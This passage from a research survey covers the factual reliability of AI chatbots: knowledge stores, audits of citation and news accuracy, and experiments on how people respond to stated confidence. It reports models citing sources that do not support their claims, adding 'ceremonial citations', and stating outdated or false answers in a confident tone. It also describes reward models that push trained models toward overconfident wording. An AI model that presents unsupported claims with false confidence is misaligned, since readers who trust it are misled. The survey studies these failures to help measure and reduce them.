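Coverage is the most obvious problem, and it is uneven. Data Commons, for example, has far more detail on the United States than on most other countries. Programs like Knowledge Vault can fill a store automatically, and a system can fall back on the web or the model's memory, as the Munich checker and Crespin and colleagues' model do, but both remedies sacrifice some reliability. A system that falls back on memory should at least mark those claims, so that a different threshold can be applied to them than to claims with a record.

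Someone also has to keep the records up to date. Knowledge Vault could not record that Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and Larry Page afterwards, because its triples had no dates. Freebase could attach dates to some facts, but Dong and colleagues found this hard to automate, since the date of a web page does not show when a fact on it began or stopped being true. Crespin and colleagues' model can use a new entry immediately, but it needs more training before it can use a new relation, meaning a new kind of fact. A model that relies on its weights is harder to keep up to date, because its developer has to retrain it for both kinds of change.

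A design that returns one answer handles disputed facts badly. Fang and Mackenzie describe a claim by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that vaccines "are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection". Their program marked it as not factual because the evidence varies with the disease and the vaccine. That verdict is defensible, but the label alone would suggest that the claim is simply false. A store can avoid this by recording who reported what about which disease. The system can then state with high confidence what a named study found, and still show the disagreement. This makes the answer longer and leaves readers to weigh some of the evidence themselves.

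Mistranslated queries are a harder problem to solve, because the result looks authoritative. Fixing the list of relations in advance helps a little. When Crespin and colleagues let a model write relation names freely, up to 11% of its queries used relations that did not exist in the database. Special tokens eliminated these errors, but a model using them can still choose a real relation that doesn't fit the question. Showing the record with its label, such as "mean density of Jupiter", partly addresses this by helping a reader notice if the record answers a different question.

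The store can be wrong, and websites may agree only because they copied from one another. Knowledge Vault counted each web domain once, but this did not rule out copying between domains. Zhao and colleagues' database has an additional risk because a language model extracted its entries. They reply that such errors are easy to trace to a particular record. Correcting that record fixes every later lookup of it, whereas an error in a model's weights may come back when the question is worded differently. This is a good argument for stores that people maintain, but it depends on someone noticing the error.

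The remaining objection is that many questions require inference from facts that nobody has combined before. Lenat and Marcus answer this with a program that reasons over the store. They say most systems use a simple form of logic to save time, but Cyc can use a much more expressive logic and still run fast enough to be practical. Outsiders have had little chance to build on this. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and reports a lukewarm reception outside the company that makes it.

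The alternative is to let a language model draw the inference from retrieved records, but this brings back the errors that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in Gemini's conclusions. A formal checker can catch these errors when the question has precise terms, such as a comparison of two planets' densities. It helps much less with knowledge that is hard to write as records, such as Dong and colleagues' examples of the difference between running and jogging, or between jazz and blues.

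## Audits of deployed systems that search or read documents

AA-Omniscience tests what models know without search, but most commercial chatbots can now look things up. Search helps a lot with short questions that have one answer. GPT-5 answered about half of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory, while *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for a reasoning version with web search. SimpleQA's own error rate is about 3%, so there is little left to improve.

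People also ask chatbots for explanations, legal analysis and news. Audits of these longer answers have found many more errors, and a common one is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim.

### Whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions from documents old enough that the models could have seen them in training. Half of the research papers were obscure, with 5 to 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.

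Each conversation has three turns. After the first and second answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and the researchers then check a sample of up to five claims per answer:

1. A program extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. A language model searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and reads full pages and PDFs.
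3. It gives one verdict on whether the cited source exists and another on whether the source supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. For example, one model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but said that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. In programming, the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

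To limit costs, Fan and colleagues tested the models on 100 questions from each of the first three subjects and on all 200 programming questions. These are the hallucination rates for the two models they tested with and without search:

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
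| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search greatly reduced the rates in research and medicine, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately. The last column below, calculated from their figures, leaves out claims whose source doesn't exist:

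| Model | Source missing | Claim unsupported | Unsupported when the source exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |

With search, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 nearly always cited real sources, but about a quarter of Opus 4.5's real citations and half of GPT-5.2's didn't support the claim. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias, which may explain why Opus 4.5 did better.

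Some of these failures could be the judge's mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers. The judge's verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time on whether a source existed, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions.

On tasks with citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again later, probably because the model treats its earlier answers as part of the evidence. On programming tasks, the hallucination rate fell because the follow-up questions tended to be about narrower problems.

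Newer models have replaced both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so these figures don't describe current products. The rates were already falling from one version to the next. Without search, GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 64.8% and GPT-5.2 averaged 53.8%.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to test when models abstain. The models abstained more often on questions about invented artworks and papers than on questions about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen nothing about an invented title, but just enough about an obscure one to prompt a guess. Familiar names can cause errors in a similar way.

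### Journalists' tests of news answers

Language models wrote most of HalluHard's questions and judged the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which used human judges and questions based on what audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

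271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. A problem with accuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of any kind, and 81% had at least a minor one.

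This table shows the share of answers with significant problems. The accuracy column, calculated from the EBU's counts, leaves out misquotations:

| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest significant factual errors, which is possible because an answer with no link can still be correct. Its sourcing score was poor largely because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, and 54% contained claims about their sources that were wrong or impossible to verify. Gemini accounted for more than half of the sourcing problems in the study. Without it, the share of answers with a significant sourcing problem falls from 31% to 18%.

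The EBU acknowledges that the test itself may explain part of Gemini's poor results. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it. The judges also worked for the broadcasters whose reputations were at stake, which might have made them stricter about attribution than an ordinary reader.

Many of the factual errors were out-of-date answers. Three assistants still named Francis as pope several weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions, which included extra ones chosen by individual broadcasters.

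The BBC's results alone suggest that the assistants were improving. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, although the two rounds used different questions. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

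Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, later tested chatbots' answers about news. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data.

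### The same questions every day for ten weeks

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Repeating the questions can show whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day, which a single round can't. Staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand, using five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes expressing uncertainty and citing good sources.

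Full Fact calls the results mixed. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere in the country.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. It reports that several chatbots gave different answers on different days when Full Fact asked when England had last won a major football trophy. On some days they correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others they answered 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

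Gemini made a subtler mistake on 4 August, when it said that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The arithmetic was right, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August, so it would have been wrong even if both starting figures had been perfectly cited.

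Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, considers the answers' confident tone the central problem. He says the tone was the same whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. The broadcasters made similar complaints. When two of them asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it denied that this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

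Comparing answers from several days would have revealed the uncertainty about the football trophy, much as semantic entropy does with repeated answers from the same day. A user who asked once would have seen only a date, with no sign that it might change the next day.

### Legal research tools and invented court cases

Some commercial legal research tools retrieve cases and statutes before answering. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that leading tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The products and their underlying models have since changed, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

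Fan and colleagues took most of the questions in HalluHard's legal section from the Stanford study, so their work gives newer results on similar material. With search, the hallucination rate was 33.0% for Opus 4.5 and 35.6% for GPT-5.2. These rates are close to Stanford's upper figure, but the two measures aren't directly comparable because HalluHard counts claims and the Stanford study counted answers. HalluHard also tested general models with web search, which may do better or worse than a tool connected to a legal database.

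Some people have submitted a model's citations to courts without checking them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026).

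The database has therefore gone from adding about three cases a day in late 2025 to about five a day in 2026. But an error rate can't be calculated from it, because it doesn't track all uses of AI in court filings, or even all fake citations, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Its 2,184 cases would be 22% of the filings in which lawyers used AI if there were 10,000 such filings, but 0.2% if there were a million. The count also leaves out invented citations that a lawyer removed before filing or that nobody noticed. It could rise even if models are improving, because more lawyers use AI, their opponents check more carefully, or judges mention the problem more often.

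The cases are still good evidence that professionals miss these errors despite having strong reasons to avoid them. They mostly involve the easier of HalluHard's two checks, whether the cited source exists, which anyone with a legal database can find out. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument is harder to spot and would not normally count as an invented citation.

### Why the error rates differ

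The audits differ in almost every part of their design:

| Audit | Who wrote the questions | Who judged | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluHard | Mostly language models and the Stanford researchers | A language model with web search | A claim whose source is missing or doesn't support it |
| EBU and BBC | Members of the public, through their searches | Journalists | An answer with a significant problem on any of five criteria |
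| Full Fact | Full Fact | Full Fact's staff | A failure on any of five criteria |
| Forum AI | Forum AI | Its own AI model | An answer that fails on accuracy, bias or choice of sources |

The unit of measurement matters most when comparing these rates. HalluHard's 30% for Opus 4.5 with search is mostly a share of claims, while the EBU's 45% is a share of answers, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean fewer faulty answers. If every claim had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five claims would have an 83% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Under the same assumption of independence, a 45% failure rate for five-claim answers would require only 11% of claims to be faulty. These conversions are rough because errors tend to cluster.

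Difficulty also varies, even within one study. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU found significant faults in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" HalluHard deliberately uses obscure material, while the EBU chose questions that its members had covered, without regard to difficulty.

The audits also define errors differently. HalluHard counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The EBU rated truth and sourcing separately, and found significant accuracy problems, including misquotations, in 20% of answers. Forum AI's 90% includes bias and the choice of sources, so it is a poor measure of how often the chatbots got their facts wrong. Forum AI's figure of nearly 36% is closer to the EBU's 20%, but it covers only elections and counts any factual error, however small.

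### What a citation tells a reader

When a system has search, a working link is only weak evidence that the claim citing it is true. On HalluHard's research questions, the cited source supported 70% of all the claims that Opus 4.5 made with search, and 76% of the claims whose source existed. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 47% and 51%.

Reading the source is much more informative than knowing that it exists. Suppose that real sources support 76% of the claims that cite them, and that 95% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones are true. (The last two figures are invented.) A reader who knows only that the source exists should be about 82% confident in the claim. Reading the source should raise that to 95% if it supports the claim and lower it to 40% if it doesn't.

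A claim supported by its source can still be false, because the source can be wrong, satirical or out of date. In the EBU study, Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity drew on a satirical column to explain why people dislike Tesla, without identifying it as satire. A claim can also be true even if its citation is useless, as Gemini's results suggest.

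More citations don't necessarily make an answer more reliable. The Finnish broadcaster Yle, an EBU member, complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims. Perplexity listed nine sources for an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but used only three, and the unused ones included an article about a mumps outbreak. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain factual errors. This may be because such answers are longer and contain more claims that could be wrong.

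If a system cites something for every claim, the presence of a citation can't rank the claims, just as signal A's constant score of 0.85 couldn't. The reader has to open the sources to rank them, which is slow. HalluHard's two students needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims from research answers, or roughly five minutes per claim.

Only 4% of respondents in a Reuters Institute survey of 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. That figure includes people who don't use chatbots, so the share among users must be higher. Worldwide, about 10% of respondents get news from a chatbot each week.

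A program could read the source instead and attach the result to each claim. HalluHard's judge does this, and its 88% agreement with people suggests that such a check would be useful but far from certain. A developer could turn the result into a factual confidence score by measuring how often claims that pass the check are true, separately for each kind of source. A claim based on a current government table should then score higher than one based on a 20-year-old news article, even if both claims match their sources exactly.

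## Studies of how people use stated confidence

A well-calibrated confidence score helps readers only if it changes their decisions in the right cases. Researchers test this by showing people a model's answers with different signs of doubt and recording what those people then believe or do. They look for *overreliance*, which is accepting a wrong answer because the system gave it, and *underreliance*, which is rejecting a correct one.

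### What readers believe and what the model computes

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as UC Irvine (2025) announced. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for trivia.

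| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | Readers', usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Readers', usual explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 0.141 | 0.781 |
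| | Readers', usual explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 0.111 | 0.689 |

When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, although the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally, so hard questions were more common than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a reader who expected its normal accuracy would have overestimated how well it did.

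A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

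In the same experiment, the researchers varied the wording between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. To simulate a model that states its confidence accurately, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence (the "matched wording" rows in the table). They chose the cut-offs between the three phrases using the same ratings, which makes the results look too good. But even when the scores were averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, better than with the usual explanations.

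On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make these more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to people who have no better answer and no way to find one. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

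### First-person and general hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 crowdworkers eight yes/no medical questions and let them look things up. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

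| What people saw | Agreed with the system | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| General hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. People who saw no AI answers did best, and 93% of them reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers.

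Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges helped by making people more cautious, which is useful when half of the answers are wrong. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. At those rates, first-person hedges raise overall accuracy only if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers are right. For general hedges, the limit is about 57%. These estimates are too rough to set a real threshold, but they suggest that a usually accurate system should hedge selectively.

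### Learning what a system's phrases mean

People can learn to use hedges that carry information. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relying on the Unreliable* with a fictional assistant called Marvin, which named the capitals of little-known countries. They first showed 25 people only the opening words of each answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. People relied on confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. Readers therefore take an answer without a hedge as a confident one.

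Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. In the group where Marvin's wording always matched whether it was right, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In the second group, Marvin gave five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the next 30, although the wording was accurate again by then. In the third group, Marvin instead hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice in 66% of those rounds, but in 98% of the next 30.

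So confident errors may do longer-lasting harm than excessive doubt. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Marvin's accurate wording also separated right from wrong answers perfectly, which no real confidence score does.

Phrases between certainty and doubt were harder to interpret, and some participants relied on them while others didn't. Reliance also depends on the language. *Relying on the Unreliable* covered only English speakers in the United States, while *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared English, German, French and Japanese, with 45 bilingual participants per language. Reliance on confident phrases ranged from about 55% to 79%. A developer who expresses a score of 0.7 as "fairly sure" therefore can't assume that readers will take it to mean 0.7.

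### Percentages and coloured words

Showing a number avoids this ambiguity, but it may not lead to better decisions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The answers were the same for everyone, but the signs of uncertainty differed:

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right |
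|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One percentage for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Doubtful words coloured red | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Coloured words raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the extra agreement brought no overall benefit.

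The diagram led people to check answers less often. They clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram helped people judge answers without outside sources, but people's accuracy did not improve.

The three displays also used different scores. The percentages came from the model's own stated confidence and the colours from token probabilities, which also depend on wording. The researchers did not select answers with accurate scores, so the experiment tested typical scores and does not show whether accurate ones would help. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which numerical confidence did help people classify sentiment and answer questions.

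Explaining a confidence score may add little. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

Highlighting could also mislead readers about the text that isn't highlighted. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked that text, even though it can include false claims that the model repeats in every sample.

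### Tests with clinicians

Professionals might use a confidence score better because they can compare the answer with their own knowledge. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) describes an experiment with 28 radiologists, oncologists and other breast cancer clinicians. An image classifier with an accuracy of 81% suggested diagnoses for ultrasound images. The clinicians agreed with it less and took longer when its confidence was low. Their diagnoses were slightly less accurate when its confidence was high, which the researchers attribute to overreliance. The abstract reports that trust rose substantially with high scores, but the detailed results show no significant rise. This small experiment did not involve a language model, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

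*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that used citations instead of scores. In it, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

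The physicians' judgment of the sources made a large difference when they and the assistant disagreed:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 77% of 121 | 34% of 50 |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 35% of 23 | 92% of 25 |

The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random. Questions where a wrong answer seems to have support may be harder, or the physicians may have been less sure of their own answers. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were least sure of their first answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who were most sure.

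Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable safeguard either. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that readers' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when they missed flaws in its reasoning.

### Ignored warnings and the preference for confident answers

The major chatbots display a standing warning that they can make mistakes, but Villavicencio and colleagues note that users often accept wrong answers anyway. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Repetition may lead people to ignore warnings, but this figure doesn't prove it, since the employees may also have been short of time. Because the warning is the same for every answer, users can't tell from it which answers to check.

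Selective hedges would be more informative, but they can make a product less popular. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges made people's answers more accurate but lowered their willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A developer who judged the design by that willingness would remove the hedges.

A similar preference can enter training through people's ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones in public collections of ratings that developers use to train reward models. A reward model trained on these collections gave an average score of 4.03 to plain answers about capital cities, 0.82 to emphatically confident ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. GPT and Llama 2 models trained with human feedback used confident phrases more often than hedges, while the base models used hedges more often.

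The ratings alone don't prove a bias against doubt, because the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. The models in the study were right 32% of the time when they hedged and 53% of the time when they used confident phrases. The reward model's scores are stronger evidence, because that test varied the wording for the same kind of question. All these models date from 2023 or earlier. A developer can counteract the preference by rewarding accurate confidence directly, as Damani and colleagues did.

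### What quiz experiments cannot show

Most participants in these studies were paid crowdworkers answering questions that someone else had chosen, and a wrong answer had no consequences outside the experiment. People asking about their own symptoms might check answers more carefully, while employees with a deadline might check less. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour could change over repeated sessions. Zhou and colleagues' 50 rounds give some idea of how people learn, but not whether they still notice hedges after months of use.

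The systems were also wrong unusually often. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues both set the error rate at 50%. This gave them enough errors to study, but it also meant that participants gained more by distrusting the system than they would have if it were right 95% of the time. Someone who rarely sees an error has less reason to check and fewer chances to learn what the hedges mean.

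Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no AI answers still gave the same answer as the system 58% of the time. Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each person's answer before showing the AI's, but answering first may make people think harder than they would if they saw the AI's answer first.

### Confidence for people and for software

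A confidence score can also be useful when no one sees it. A program can compare the score with a threshold and then search for evidence, ask a second model, pass the question to a person or withhold the claim. The program applies a threshold of 0.9 the same way every time, however long the explanation is. This use requires a score that is calibrated and ranks claims well, while a reader needs a sign that is easy to understand and something useful to do about the doubt.

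A language model can also apply a threshold itself. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested how a model responded to thresholds stated in its instructions, using 11,000 trials with SimpleQA questions. The model's confidence predicted its behaviour better than question difficulty did. This shows that confidence can guide a model's decisions, but a model with poor confidence scores would still make poor ones.

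With current confidence scores, withholding every doubtful answer also withholds many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that AUROCs on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, and gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. Checking doubtful answers loses fewer correct ones, because the program can still show the user an answer that falls below the threshold if it finds evidence for it.

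Suppose a biography contains 40 claims and 12 of them score below the threshold. At five minutes per claim, roughly the pace of HalluHard's human checkers, a reader would need an hour to check them, and few would do so. A program could search for evidence on all 12 before showing the text, attach what it finds, and mark only the claims that remain unsupported, so the reader would see fewer warnings. The search would still have to be accurate, because Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that even a specialist who had the right answer can accept a false claim when a source appears to support it.
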